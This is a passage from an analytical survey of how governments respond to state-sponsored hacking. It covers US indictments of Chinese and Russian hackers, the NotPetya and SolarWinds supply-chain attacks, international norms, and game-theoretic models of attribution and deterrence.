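By 2018 American officials and security companies agreed that the thefts had resumed. Johnson (2018), in *China backed off from hacking U.S. companies*, reported break-ins at companies working on biomedicine, robotics, cloud computing and artificial intelligence. William Evanina, the head of American counterintelligence, said the agreement had produced a "lull", according to Defense One (2018). That November Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement.

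In November 2017, some months after the hacking group APT3 disappeared, prosecutors also charged three employees of Boyusec, the company behind it, with hacking Siemens and other firms. In late 2018 they charged two Chinese intelligence officers with stealing from thirteen companies, and then charged two members of APT10. Goldsmith and Williams point out that several of the thefts in these cases took place after Xi's pledge.

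Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the return. China may never have meant to stop. On this view, it was already planning to move commercial spying from the army's easily detected hackers to more skilled ones at the Ministry of State Security, a civilian intelligence service, and the agreement won it diplomatic credit for a pause that would have happened anyway. Alternatively, China may have kept the agreement while it benefited from doing so, and dropped it when the Trump administration imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment.

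The move to the ministry is well supported, and the Council on Foreign Relations also reported that attacks had become more targeted and sophisticated. But the tariffs can't explain everything, because some of the thefts in the American charges happened before the trade war began in 2018. If China was only reorganising, the threat of sanctions achieved little beyond a promise. If it was keeping a bargain, the threat did work, but only until the United States began imposing the penalty for other reasons and China had nothing left to lose by breaking its word.

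### What charges can do without an arrest

Few of the accused hackers reached a court. In July 2019 the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, published a tally by Erin Whittaker of 39 American hacking indictments since 2014 against people outside the country's reach. The indictments named 120 people, 66 of them working for states and 54 ordinary criminals. The cases against ordinary criminals had led to thirteen arrests, extraditions or convictions, and the cases against state hackers to only two.

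Hinck and Maurer used a broader definition that included online influence campaigns and cases where they suspected state involvement, even if prosecutors had not alleged it. They counted 93 defendants in 24 cases. Police had arrested 6% of them, or about six people. Some of those arrested lived outside the country they were helping. Canadian police, for example, arrested Karim Baratov for his part in a Russian operation against Yahoo.

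On this record, Hinck and Maurer concluded that charges do not hurt states enough to make them stop hacking. They argued that charges should not be judged only as a deterrent, because prosecutors can use them for other purposes. The most immediate is attribution, since a detailed indictment can persuade independent experts who doubt a bare government statement, and it supports security companies that have already reached the same conclusion. Charges are also a way to respond to victims who want the government to act. American banks, for instance, had demanded a public response to Iranian attacks on their websites before prosecutors charged the hackers in 2016.

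Charges can also disrupt an operation, especially one that relies on contractors. A freelance hacker who cannot travel or do business abroad may decide that working for an intelligence service isn't worth it, and the service may not want to employ someone whose name is public. This is plausible, but Maurer and Hinck acknowledged in *What's the Point of Charging Foreign State-Linked Hackers?* (2019) that hardly anyone had followed up on what happened to the people charged.

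Criminal charges can also prepare the way for other penalties. In 2018, in the same week that prosecutors charged the Chinese chipmaker Fujian Jinhua over stolen American designs, the Commerce Department cut off the company's supply of American components, which probably hurt it more than the charge did. Hinck and Maurer also hoped that, over time, a series of specific cases would help define what states may not do online, and that allies would join in.

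Hinck and Maurer recommended "persistent law enforcement", in which charges become a routine consequence that states should expect if they use hackers. They also recognised the risk that each charge would exert less diplomatic pressure as charges became more common. They mention an experiment at Israeli day-care centres, where a fine meant to discourage parents from collecting their children late made lateness more common, because parents came to see the fine as a price. A state may well see charges in the same way if it expects them only to stop a few of its officers from taking holidays abroad.

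### Hackers who want status and hackers who want money

Nguyen (2022) is more optimistic about charges without arrests, called "bare indictments" in the political science dissertation *Facing the Faceless Adversaries*. Nguyen borrows from research on crime, where other people's disapproval can deter offenders as well as prison does, and argues that publicly calling a hacker a criminal works similarly and also damages the standing of the hacker's country.

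For a dissertation, Nguyen assembled a dataset of charges under the main American computer crime law, then used case studies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea to infer each attacker's motives from its behavior. Nguyen concludes that charges tend to deter attackers who seek status, because being labeled a criminal denies them that status. Charges can also deter people who hack for the thrill, if the trouble outweighs the fun. They tend not to deter attackers who want money. For example, North Korea's Lazarus Group, which steals to raise revenue for the government, carried on after prosecutors charged one of its programmers.

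This theory explains some of the record, but the results depend heavily on how Nguyen classifies each attacker. Nguyen treats Unit 61398 as seeking prestige for China through scientific and business success. Yet the unit was stealing cost figures and trade strategies for Chinese companies, which looks at least as much like seeking profit. Nguyen also classes the Iranians behind SamSam, malware that locked victims' files and demanded a ransom, as thrill-seekers. Their attacks stopped once the charges became public, which would count against the theory if they were classed as profit-seekers instead.

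The timing of the Chinese decline is central to Nguyen's argument, but it has the same rival explanations discussed earlier. Nguyen accepts that earlier data had not rigorously proved that charges cause attackers to stop, and case studies with inferred motives can't really prove it either. Nguyen also discusses failures, including charges against the Chinese group APT40 and against Russians who spread disinformation. One of the dissertation's more useful suggestions, which fits the events of 2015 well, is that sanctions work better as a threat than alongside charges, because an attacker already under sanctions has less to fear.

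### The Sandworm charges

On 19 October 2020 the United States charged six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Security researchers call the unit Sandworm. Prosecutors accused the officers of attacking Ukraine's power grid, releasing the destructive program NotPetya, hacking Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign, and disrupting the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea while planting clues that pointed to North Korea. Other alleged targets included government and media websites in Georgia, and laboratories and inspectors investigating the poisoning of a former Russian spy in Britain.

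In *The Puzzle of the GRU Indictment*, written two weeks before a presidential election, Goldsmith (2020) found the announcement of the charges baffling. Officials had described the worst series of cyberattacks ever linked to one group, and then shown that they could do very little about it. Goldsmith accepted that the limits on travel were "not nothing" and that nobody could know whether the charges had deterred Russia at the margins, but thought that other hostile states would learn how weak the American response was.

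Just Security's *The Latest GRU Indictment* (2020) added that the public learned little new from the charges, since governments or researchers had already blamed Russia for every campaign in them. One defendant, Anatoliy Kovalev, was already under American sanctions and a 2018 indictment for interfering in the 2016 election. The article does not point to any hacking by Kovalev after the 2018 indictment, so his second indictment is weak evidence that the first failed to deter him.

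The article's concern that charges can reveal secrets is more convincing. The detail in the charges suggested that American investigators had deep access to the GRU's systems, and an outside researcher worked out that the FBI had almost certainly found the officers' photographs with a Russian face-recognition website. The GRU could respond by removing such pictures. An earlier Just Security article had proposed leaving state hackers to military and intelligence agencies, which could disrupt the hackers' operations without publishing evidence, and having prosecutors pursue ordinary criminals.

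The best-known defence of charging Russian officers came on 4 October 2018, before the Sandworm case, when the United States charged seven GRU officers with hacking anti-doping agencies and other organisations. When the team could not break in remotely, some members flew to the target with equipment for intercepting its Wi-Fi. Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, wrote that day that these officers "won't be able to do that anymore", Federal Times reported.

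Alperovitch had a good point about operations that require travel. But Dutch intelligence had already caught four of the officers outside the headquarters of the chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague that April and expelled them, so they were probably no longer useful abroad by the time they were charged. The GRU could also send people whose names were not public, although that became harder. After the officers' names became public, the investigative group Bellingcat used a vehicle register to identify 305 possible GRU operatives.

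The travel argument applies much less to Sandworm, whose power-grid and NotPetya attacks did not require officers to visit their victims. The charges still made foreign travel riskier for those officers. In CSIS's *The Russian Cyber Indictments*, Lewis wrote that Russia regularly warns its hackers about the danger of arrest abroad, and that the government hates the charges. Sean Kanuck, a former American intelligence officer, wondered whether public charges might discourage talented people from becoming state hackers. There is little evidence either way, and even Lewis thought that charges would not change Russia's behaviour without further penalties.

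Hechler defended the Sandworm charges as support for joint accusations against Russia, an argument that does not depend on the charges deterring the GRU directly. Most of the victims were outside the United States, and Hechler thought that countries accusing Russia together, with evidence others could examine, had a better chance of restraining it than the United States did alone. In February 2020 the United States and many of its allies blamed Russia for the attacks on Georgia, and critics complained that they gave no hard evidence. The indictment provided that evidence eight months later.

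## NotPetya and SolarWinds: states blamed for supply-chain attacks, 2017–2021

The joint accusation over Georgia followed a pattern that Western governments had set in February 2018, when they blamed Russian military intelligence for NotPetya, a destructive program that had spread around the world from Ukraine. In April 2021 many of the same governments blamed a different Russian agency for spying on American government departments and companies through software made by SolarWinds. In both cases the hackers hid malicious code in software updates that customers had good reason to trust. NotPetya destroyed data indiscriminately, whereas the SolarWinds hackers chose their victims and secretly copied their data.

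### NotPetya

M.E.Doc was an accounting program that most Ukrainian businesses used to file their taxes. Hackers tampered with three of its updates, on 14 April, 15 May and 22 June 2017, according to *Analysis of TeleBots’ cunning backdoor* (2017) by the Slovak security company ESET. ESET thought the hackers must have had the program's source code. The backdoor they added collected email passwords and each company's official registration number, which they could use to identify whose computer they were on. It sent this data to M.E.Doc's own update server along with the program's routine checks for new versions, so victims' networks showed no connection to an unfamiliar server.

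*The MeDoc Connection*, a report by the American company Cisco's Talos unit, reconstructs the attack from M.E.Doc's logs. On the morning of 27 June, the hackers logged in to the update server with an administrator's stolen password and redirected its traffic to a machine they controlled. For just over three hours they used the backdoor to send NotPetya to M.E.Doc's customers. Then they restored the server's settings, and later that day they wiped their own machine.

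NotPetya encrypted a computer's data and displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin, as ordinary ransomware does. But its creators kept no record of the keys, so paying could not recover the data.

NotPetya spread between computers using two tools. EternalBlue, which the American National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked in April 2017, broke into computers that lacked a recent Microsoft update. Mimikatz then took administrators' passwords from their memory, and NotPetya used the passwords to get into computers that did have the update. A single computer without the update could therefore expose a whole company, and a multinational with one office in Ukraine could lose its network worldwide.

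Ukrainian police confirmed that NotPetya had affected more than 2,000 companies in Ukraine. *Responding to "the Most Destructive and Costly Cyberattack in History"* (2018), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, put the damage at 10% of Ukraine's computers and 0.5% of its GDP. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a study by economists at the American central bank, has the best-documented figures for other countries. The economists searched company filings and newspapers and found eight large listed companies that had reported losses totaling about $1.8 billion, including $670 million at the drug maker Merck, $400 million at FedEx and $300 million at the shipping company Maersk.

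The economists also estimated that these companies' customers lost another $7.3 billion because they could not get goods or services. That estimate is much less certain. *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers* (Roland, 2020) reported that the first version of the study put this loss at $15 billion. The most quoted total is $10 billion, which *Indicting Russia’s Most Destructive Cyberwar Unit* (Baram) repeats without a source. That figure comes from a White House estimate that the journalist Andy Greenberg reported in 2018.

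Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites ESET as saying that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. The 80% is probably a share of infected computers, because Ukraine's loss, 0.5% of GDP, was only about half a billion dollars, far less than the eight foreign companies lost.

ESET blamed the group it calls TeleBots, better known as Sandworm, within a week of the attack, but governments took nearly eight months. On 15 February 2018 Britain said the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible, and the United States followed within hours. Australia, Canada, Denmark and New Zealand joined them, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *NotPetya* also lists statements by Estonia, Lithuania and Ukraine. Russia's embassy in London replied that the accusation was "not backed by any evidence", according to TASS's *Russian embassy calls UK Foreign Office’s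 accusations an attempt to demonize Russia* (2018).

The White House's *Statement from the Press Secretary* called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate" and promised "international consequences". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week in Review* (2018) noted that the other governments' statements that week contained no such promise. When a reporter asked what the consequences would be, an official said only, "We are not going to forecast our moves" (Government Executive's *White House Threatens ‘Consequences’ for 2017 Russian Cyberattack* (2018)). That answer gave Russia no way to work out how the United States would respond to a second NotPetya, though such secrecy may be sensible before a military strike.

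The first penalty came a month later and was small. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Cyber Actors for Interference with the 2016 U.S. Elections* announced sanctions in March 2018 on five organisations and 19 people, most of them for interfering in the election. The part that covered NotPetya named the GRU and six of its officials, but the GRU and four of those officials had been under American sanctions since December 2016, so the list added only two people. In June the United States sanctioned some Russian organisations that it believed had helped the hackers.

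The European Union did not impose its own sanctions until July 2020, three years after the attack. They were its first for hacking and covered four Russians and a GRU unit, according to RFE/RL's *Russian Intelligence Hit In First Ever EU Sanctions Against Cyberattacks* (2020). *Si vis cyber pacem, para sanctiones*, published by CCDCOE, a research centre linked to NATO, describes the sanctions as a braver policy than naming and shaming. But the EU insisted that imposing them was separate from holding any state responsible. SWP's *The Attribution Dividend* (2024) traces this position to the rule that each member government decides for itself whom to blame. The United States brought criminal charges against six GRU officers that October.

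There is no sign that the GRU paused. In March 2018, a month after Britain had accused it, it tried to get into the British Foreign Office's computers, according to the ministry's *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks*. In April its officers went to The Hague to hack the chemical weapons watchdog. The same month, ESET caught the NotPetya group trying to install a new backdoor, according to the company's *New TeleBots backdoor* (2018). In 2019 the GRU attacked websites in Georgia. The attack on the Winter Olympics is weaker evidence, because it took place a few days before the joint accusation.

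Sandworm also continued its supply-chain attacks. In 2024, Ukraine's cyber response team reported that the group had attacked around twenty critical infrastructure sites, partly through their suppliers. Liang and Kerttunen (2024) cite the report in *SolarWinds*, a case study for a European research group that tracks cyber incidents.

### SolarWinds

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion program lets large organisations monitor their networks. Orion had about 33,000 customers and needed wide access to their systems, which made it a good place for intruders to hide.

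Liang and Kerttunen describe a slow and careful operation against SolarWinds. By January 2019 the hackers were using an employee's account for remote access. That September they tested a tool for inserting code into the company's build system, and on 20 February 2020 they used it to add a backdoor called Sunburst. The tool replaced a genuine file with a tampered one just before the system compiled and signed the program. Between March and June, SolarWinds sent the compromised program to its customers with a valid signature.

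As many as 18,000 customers downloaded the tampered update. Sunburst, the backdoor it contained, did nothing for two weeks and then began gathering information about the system it was on. The hackers could use it only if the customer's server could reach the internet, and they went further only if the customer interested them. In those networks they installed a second backdoor and worked through that, so that anyone who caught them would be less likely to find Sunburst.

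Liang and Kerttunen estimate that this second stage affected fewer than 100 customers, or about one in 180 of those who received the update. Nextgov's *The Hack Roundup* (2021) reports a slightly higher count from the American government, of nine federal agencies and 100 companies. The victims included the State Department, the Treasury and Microsoft, whose source code the hackers were able to read. Investigators reported "significant impact" at six EU institutions.

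The Justice Department noticed unusual activity in May 2020, but neither the companies it consulted nor SolarWinds found the cause. In November FireEye discovered that hackers had broken into its own network and stolen the tools it used to test clients' defences. It disclosed the break-in on 8 December, and the tampering with Orion became public on 13 December, about nine months after the first malicious update.

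Formal attribution took four months from that date, about half as long as it had taken for NotPetya. Journalists pointed to Russia immediately. President Trump played down the link, while his secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, blamed Russia on the radio. On 5 January 2021 American agencies called the operation "likely" Russian. On 15 April the Biden administration named the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, with "high confidence".

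Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Poland joined the accusation, and NATO supported it. The EU, Latvia and France expressed only solidarity or diplomatic support. Russia said that it "does not conduct offensive operations in the cyber domain".

This time the United States announced penalties on the day it assigned blame, as described in the White House's *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021). It sanctioned six Russian technology companies that worked for the intelligence services, expelled ten people from Russia's diplomatic mission, and barred American banks from buying newly issued Russian government bonds. American agencies also publicly identified the software flaws that the SVR was using to break in and explained how to fix them, which would have hindered the SVR even if its officers did not care about the other measures.

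But the same announcement covered election interference and the occupation of Crimea, so the Kremlin could not easily tell how much of the punishment was for SolarWinds. The law firm Mayer Brown (2021) called the sanctions "relatively limited". The Washington Times (2021) reported that Michael McCaul, the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, feared they would "fail to establish a credible deterrent". Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had promised a mix of "tools seen and unseen", so there may also have been unannounced penalties.

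The SVR continued to target technology companies. Later in 2021 it broke into Synnex, a supplier to the Republican National Committee, although it is unclear whether Synnex was the real target. In 2023 it got into email accounts at Hewlett Packard Enterprise, including those of cybersecurity staff, and then into the accounts of senior managers and security officials at Microsoft. The Microsoft breach led to others at federal agencies and organisations linked to the company.

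As Liang and Kerttunen describe them, none of these three cases involved a tampered update. The SVR may have decided that the method was no longer worth the effort once every large software company was looking for it. Or it may have used the method again without anyone noticing, since the Orion operation stayed hidden for most of a year. Either way, it still wanted the same kind of victim, as one would expect of a spy agency that valued suppliers as a way to reach their customers.

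### Sabotage and spying

NotPetya was easy to condemn. It shut down ports, halted vaccine production and left some American hospitals unable to create electronic records for more than a week. Governments had already agreed at the United Nations that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime, and most of the countries affected were not at war with anyone. In its statement, *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*, the UK Foreign Office stressed the attack's "indiscriminate design" and noted that it had also hit Russian businesses. SWP suggests that governments publicly attribute sabotage more often than spying partly because people can see the effects and want a response.

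SolarWinds was harder to condemn because it looked to many people like ordinary espionage. The SVR was spying on the American government, as American agencies spy on Russia's. The United States has also spied through supply chains. For decades the CIA secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines to foreign governments. According to *Illegal* (Coco, Dias and van Benthem, 2022), early commentary on SolarWinds overwhelmingly concluded that the operation was lawful, or at least politically legitimate.

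This "espionage exception" restrains accusers because they have spies of their own to protect. It also explains the careful wording of the American announcement in 2021. The United States objected that the SVR could have spied on or disrupted more than 16,000 computer systems and that private companies bore most of the cost of cleaning up, but it did not say that Russia had no right to spy on the State Department.

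Coco and colleagues, who are international lawyers, think the early commentators were wrong about the law. They accept that international law has no general ban on spying, but argue that it has no exemption for spying either. An operation that violates another state's sovereignty or people's human rights is illegal even if its aim was to collect intelligence. They conclude that SolarWinds was probably illegal under most of the rules they considered.

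Sovereignty is the weak point, because states disagree about whether a separate rule on it exists in cyberspace and, if so, whether an intrusion that breaks nothing would violate it. Britain, which joined the accusation over SolarWinds, is among those that deny such a rule exists. Another law professor, Kristen Eichensehr, argued in the same journal that the operation was not illegal.

A better argument against the SolarWinds operation is that Russia put a backdoor into thousands of uninvolved organisations to reach its targets. One can object to this without settling whether the operation was legal, and while accepting that Russia will try to read the State Department's email.

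NotPetya shows why bystanders should worry even about a backdoor that so far has only collected information. Customers running a tampered version of M.E.Doc were in much the same position as Orion's customers three years later, with a hidden backdoor that collected information and could receive commands. ESET described it as a "cyberespionage and cybersabotage platform". A customer who examined the code on 26 June 2017 could not have learned from it that the attackers would use the backdoor to destroy data the next day. A backdoor's purpose is even harder to judge when someone finds it before its owner has used it, as happened with the open-source tool XZ Utils in 2024.

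Coco and colleagues add that the hack damaged public trust in software updates. This damage is serious because updates are how most people fix known flaws. Many companies were already slow to install them for fear of breaking something, which is one reason NotPetya spread so far. If they also come to fear that an update may contain a Russian backdoor, they will leave more machines vulnerable to other attackers.

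The SVR was more selective than the GRU. It left alone more than 99% of the thousands of networks it could access. The GRU could identify each company by its registration number through the M.E.Doc backdoor, but it sent out a program that spread regardless of who owned the computer. The Orion customers that the SVR left alone still had to search their networks, and they learned of its restraint only afterwards. They also depended on the hackers not changing their minds and on no one else discovering how to get in the same way.

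Microsoft, a victim of the SolarWinds attack whose software the hackers also abused, asked Congress for clearer international rules against indiscriminate and disproportionate supply-chain attacks. Such rules could still allow ordinary spying. But their drafters would have to decide whether to judge an attack indiscriminate by how many organisations received the malicious code (18,000 for SolarWinds) or by how many the hackers exploited (fewer than 100).

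### The supply-chain norm

In 2015, two years before NotPetya, a United Nations group of experts from 20 governments, including Russia and the United States, agreed on voluntary norms for cyberspace, which the General Assembly endorsed. Under one of these norms, states should take "reasonable steps to ensure the integrity of the supply chain" so that users can have confidence in the products they buy, and should seek to prevent "the use of harmful hidden functions".

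A government that plants a backdoor in another country's software can hardly claim to follow the spirit of this norm, but the wording is looser. Much of it reads as advice to governments about looking after their own suppliers, and a state could argue that a hidden function used only for spying is not "harmful."

The norm is voluntary, so no court can rule that a state has broken it. No inspector checks whether states comply, and enforcement depends on what other states choose to do. Coco and colleagues point out that international law protects the states and people who use the products, not supply chains as such, so a victim has to show which of their rights the tampering violated.

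The United States made little use of the norm even when it had a good opportunity. In April 2021 it accused Russia of compromising a supply chain but did not say that Russia had broken the 2015 agreement. The announcement's only mention of "non-binding peacetime norms" was in an offer to train foreign officials.

This looks like a missed chance. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Paulus, 2023) compared 164 public attributions by the United States, Germany, Australia and Japan, and found that governments use them partly to deter conduct and partly to mark it as inappropriate. Marking conduct as inappropriate works better if the accuser says which rule it broke. Perhaps American officials did not want to endorse a rule that might constrain their own agencies.

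### Why there was no second NotPetya

No supply-chain attack since NotPetya has done as much damage, but that is weak evidence that the accusations and sanctions of 2018 deterred attackers.

Such attacks are rare. If one happened every ten years on average without any deterrence (an invented figure), there would still be about an even chance of seeing none in the next seven years. Perfect deterrence would make seven quiet years certain, so observing them only doubles the odds that deterrence is perfect. Someone who had thought the chance of that was one in five should now think it is one in three.

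The GRU may also never have wanted an attack on that scale. Crosignani and colleagues say NotPetya spread "inadvertently" beyond its original target. British ministers called the release reckless, which is consistent with an accident. If the worldwide spread was a mistake, the lack of similar spread in later attacks may show only that the GRU did not repeat it.

The mistake also needed unusual conditions. The hackers had a powerful American tool that had leaked two months earlier, and they controlled a program that most businesses in one country had to keep installed. Columbia SIPA (2022) notes that millions of computers still lacked the update that would have blocked the tool, even after the WannaCry ransomware outbreak used it in May 2017 and caused about $4 billion in losses. As companies patched their machines, the attack became harder to repeat in the same form, which is an example of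 denial rather than punishment.

NotPetya harmed the GRU's own interests well before any government accused it. The hackers gave up access to the 80% of Ukrainian businesses that used M.E.Doc, which Cisco Talos called "a significant loss in operational capability". The malware also infected Russian companies, and the Council on Foreign Relations lists the oil company Rosneft among the suspected victims. A Russian commander could have learned from these losses without the British or American statements. The attack is also a better example of entanglement than most, since it hurt the attacker's own country.

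The GRU's later behaviour does not suggest that it had become reluctant to carry out sabotage or supply-chain attacks. It carried out further destructive operations, and by 2024 it was again reaching Ukrainian infrastructure through suppliers. Russia did not become careful enough to spare bystanders either. Its attack on the satellite company Viasat at the start of its 2022 invasion of Ukraine also disconnected customers elsewhere in Europe.

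The reaction to NotPetya may still have had a narrower effect, making Russian officers more reluctant to release programs that spread by themselves across the world. The record is consistent with this, and a state might well fear how its rivals would respond to a second outbreak even if they did little after the first. But NotPetya also damaged Russian companies, which would have made the officers more cautious at the same time. To separate the two effects, we would need to know what the GRU's planners said to one another after June 2017, and whether anything changed when governments publicly blamed Russia the following February.

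## Theories of blame and retaliation, 2017–2022

Nobody outside the GRU knows how its planners reacted to being blamed for NotPetya. Scholars have tried to make up for this kind of missing evidence by asking what a sensible attacker and victim would do, given what each stands to gain or lose. Two groups wrote formal models. Others argued from past operations, and some of these concluded that governments should stop relying on deterrence in cyberspace.

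### The blame game

The victim decides whether to name anyone and may have good reasons not to, but the attacker's inequality treated the chance of being named as a fixed number. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) modelled the victim's decision as a game between an attacker and a victim.

The attacker moves first. If it attacks, it gains G and the victim loses L. The victim then either blames the attacker publicly or keeps quiet. If the attacker is vulnerable to blame, it loses l when blamed and the victim gains g, which might be a better reputation or the proceeds of a counterattack. If the attacker is invulnerable, blame does nothing to it, and the victim loses C because it has advertised its own weakness or provoked another attack. A victim that keeps quiet loses n, for example through public anger at its inaction.

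An attacker may be vulnerable because the victim can hack it back, or because news of the attack would embarrass it at a delicate moment in its foreign relations. It may be invulnerable because nobody can trace the attack convincingly, or because the victim has no suitable reply. For example, China or North Korea would like to steal industrial secrets from the United States, but may have few that the United States wants.

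A victim that knows it faces a vulnerable attacker should always blame it. A victim that doesn't know has to go by v, its estimate of the chance that the attacker is vulnerable. It has lost L either way, so it compares what it can expect from blaming, v × g − (1 − v) × C, with what it can expect from silence, −n. Blaming is the better choice only if:

v > (C − n) / (g + C)

In an example with invented numbers, accusing an attacker has a payoff for the victim of 4 if the attacker is vulnerable and −6 if not, while silence has a payoff of −1. The victim should accuse only if the chance that the attacker is vulnerable exceeds (6 − 1) / (4 + 6), or 50%. At a 30% chance, it expects 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 6 = −3 from accusing and −1 from silence, so it keeps quiet. If public anger lowers the payoff of silence to −4, the threshold falls to 20% and the victim should accuse, although the accusation is no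 more likely to hurt the attacker. An accusation that a government makes under such pressure is therefore poor evidence that it expects to deter anyone.

Even a victim that knows exactly who attacked it may be right to say nothing. Edwards and colleagues cite Syria, which did not at first blame Israel for destroying a nuclear site Syria was building, and Japan, which did not directly accuse China of halting rare-earth exports to it during a dispute over a detained boat captain. Neither Syria nor Japan could have retaliated in a way that hurt the other country. Robert Axelrod, one of the four researchers, gave the same reason in R&D World for not always blaming a hacker: "the attacker may not be vulnerable".

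Now suppose an attacker gains 10 from an operation and loses 6 if the victim blames it. The attacker is vulnerable to blame and knows the victim will name it, but it attacks anyway because it still comes out 4 ahead. Better attribution cannot prevent the attack, since the attacker already expects to be caught. To deter it, the victim has to raise the loss above 10 or cut the gain below 6.

Edwards and colleagues go too far, even by their own results, in concluding that a victim rarely benefits from getting better at attribution. Attribution can deter attackers, but only those that would lose more from blame than they gain from the attack. Suppose an attacker would gain 4 from an attack and lose 10 from being blamed, and the victim assigns blame only when it is sure who attacked. The attacker will strike if it thinks there is less than a 40% chance that the victim knows enough to blame it,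 so convincing it that the chance is 60% would deter it. Edwards and colleagues also say that peace would be more stable if both sides improved their attribution, because a state that cannot tell who is attacking it is a likely victim and may decide to strike first.

The model's biggest weakness is that it takes an attacker's vulnerability as given, so governments cannot use it to work out which states are vulnerable. Edwards and colleagues suggest that Russia was invulnerable in 2016, when President Obama doubted that public shaming would work on it, and that the fall in Chinese commercial hacking may be an example of a vulnerable attacker's behavior. But the causes of that fall are disputed, so it can illustrate the model but not test it.

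### Hiding behind a more aggressive state

The blame game model has only one suspect. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models several states that may attack a defender. The defender sees only an imperfect clue about what happened, so it can make mistakes.

The defender can miss an attack, as Iran did for more than a year while the Stuxnet worm damaged its nuclear centrifuges and its engineers suspected faulty parts. The defender can also raise a false alarm. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to hack its voter database, but the attempt was a test by hackers the party's Michigan branch had hired. Finally, the defender can blame the wrong attacker. In 1998 the United States suspected Iraq of breaking into military computers and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, the apparent source of the attacks.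 The hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

The defender gains y if it retaliates against the right attacker. If it retaliates against the wrong one, it still gains y but loses 1, which is more than y. It therefore retaliates only when the probability that it has identified the right attacker is above 1 − y. If y is 0.25, for example, that probability must be above 75%. Each attacker strikes if the benefit outweighs the resulting increase in its risk of retaliation.

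Under these rules, each attacker's choices affect the others', even if they never communicate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states leave similar traces and the first carries out four of every five such attacks. When the next attack comes, the defender is 80% sure that the first state is responsible, and retaliates. If the second state then becomes as active as the first, the defender is only 50% sure and does nothing, so the first state can attack more freely too.

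This has a limit, because suspicion depends on how active the states are relative to one another. If they all double their attacks, each remains at least as suspect as before. But it is still a reason not to concentrate on the worst offenders, as the Pentagon's 2018 cyber strategy did with Russia and China. If the United States assumed that every attack came from one of those two, a quieter state could attack it without any risk.

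Baliga and colleagues show that detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence. In their invented example, Iran defends itself against Israel and Saudi Arabia. At first it misses a third of each country's attacks. The Israeli attacks it detects all look Israeli. Of the Saudi attacks it detects, half look Israeli and half are unmistakably Saudi. Then Iran starts to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but these look Saudi.

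| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Israeli attacks that Iran detects | 67% | 100% |
| Chance that an Israeli-looking attack is Israeli | 76% | 67% |
| Chance that a Saudi-looking attack is Saudi | 100% | 50% |
| Does Iran retaliate? (It must be more than 75% sure) | Yes | No |
| How often Israel attacks when it has the chance | 80% | 100% |
| How often Saudi Arabia attacks when it has the chance | 50% | 100% |

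Iran can no longer be confident that attacks that look Saudi are Saudi, so it stops retaliating against them. Saudi Arabia then faces no retaliation and attacks at every opportunity. As a result, more of the attacks that look Israeli are actually Saudi, and Iran's confidence about those falls below 75% as well. Iran stops retaliating altogether, so Israel also attacks whenever it can.

In the model, however, detecting more attacks always helps if the defender can identify who carried out the newly detected attacks as reliably as the old ones. The model leaves out the most practical use of detection, which is removing the intruder. A defender that stopped looking for ambiguous attacks could easily lose more through undetected intrusions than it gained in deterrence.

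Better evidence can also make attacks more likely. Suppose American investigators discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, but can find it in only some North Korean attacks. An attack that comes from North Korean servers but lacks the snippet now looks more like a false alarm, so the United States becomes less willing to respond to it. In Baliga and colleagues' numerical example, the chance that North Korea attacks rises from a quarter to a third. Public attribution may face a similar problem, since a government that publishes unusually good evidence in one case invites people to ask for equally good evidence in the next.

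The model also predicts that hackers will impersonate aggressive states with a recognisable style, because defenders will readily believe those states are guilty. Russian hackers posed as North Koreans at the 2018 Olympics, and others used Iranian tools to break into organisations in the Middle East. China's reputation makes Chinese computers a tempting base for other countries' hackers, which lets Chinese hackers plausibly blame foreigners for their own attacks.

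Baliga and colleagues were writing about weapons, but another of their results is relevant to naming attackers. In their model, gaining a harsher way to retaliate always strengthens deterrence, but gaining a milder one can weaken it, because a defender that isn't sure who attacked will be tempted to use the mild response instead of the harsh one. An accusation with a few symbolic sanctions is a mild response. It weakens deterrence if it replaces a harsher response, but it can help a little if the government would otherwise have done nothing.

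They advise committing in advance to strong retaliation when the evidence is clear, and sometimes holding back more than usual when it isn't. They also recommend focusing threats on the states that are easiest to deter, which may not be the most aggressive. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, written for a general audience, the same three scholars accept that the United States "cannot deter or retaliate against every cyberattack".

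### Constant contest instead of threats

In both models the victim waits for an attack and then responds. This is a mistake, according to Michael Fischerkeller, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which does research for the American government, and Richard Harknett, a political scientist. In *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017), published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, they proposed replacing restraint and reaction with "persistent engagement".

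Deterrence is meant to keep adversaries apart, as when an army stays on its own side of a border. Computer networks have no such borders, and rival states are in constant contact. *Toward a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (Fischerkeller, 2017) adds the familiar problem of attribution and argues that states that show restraint are losing ground to states that don't.

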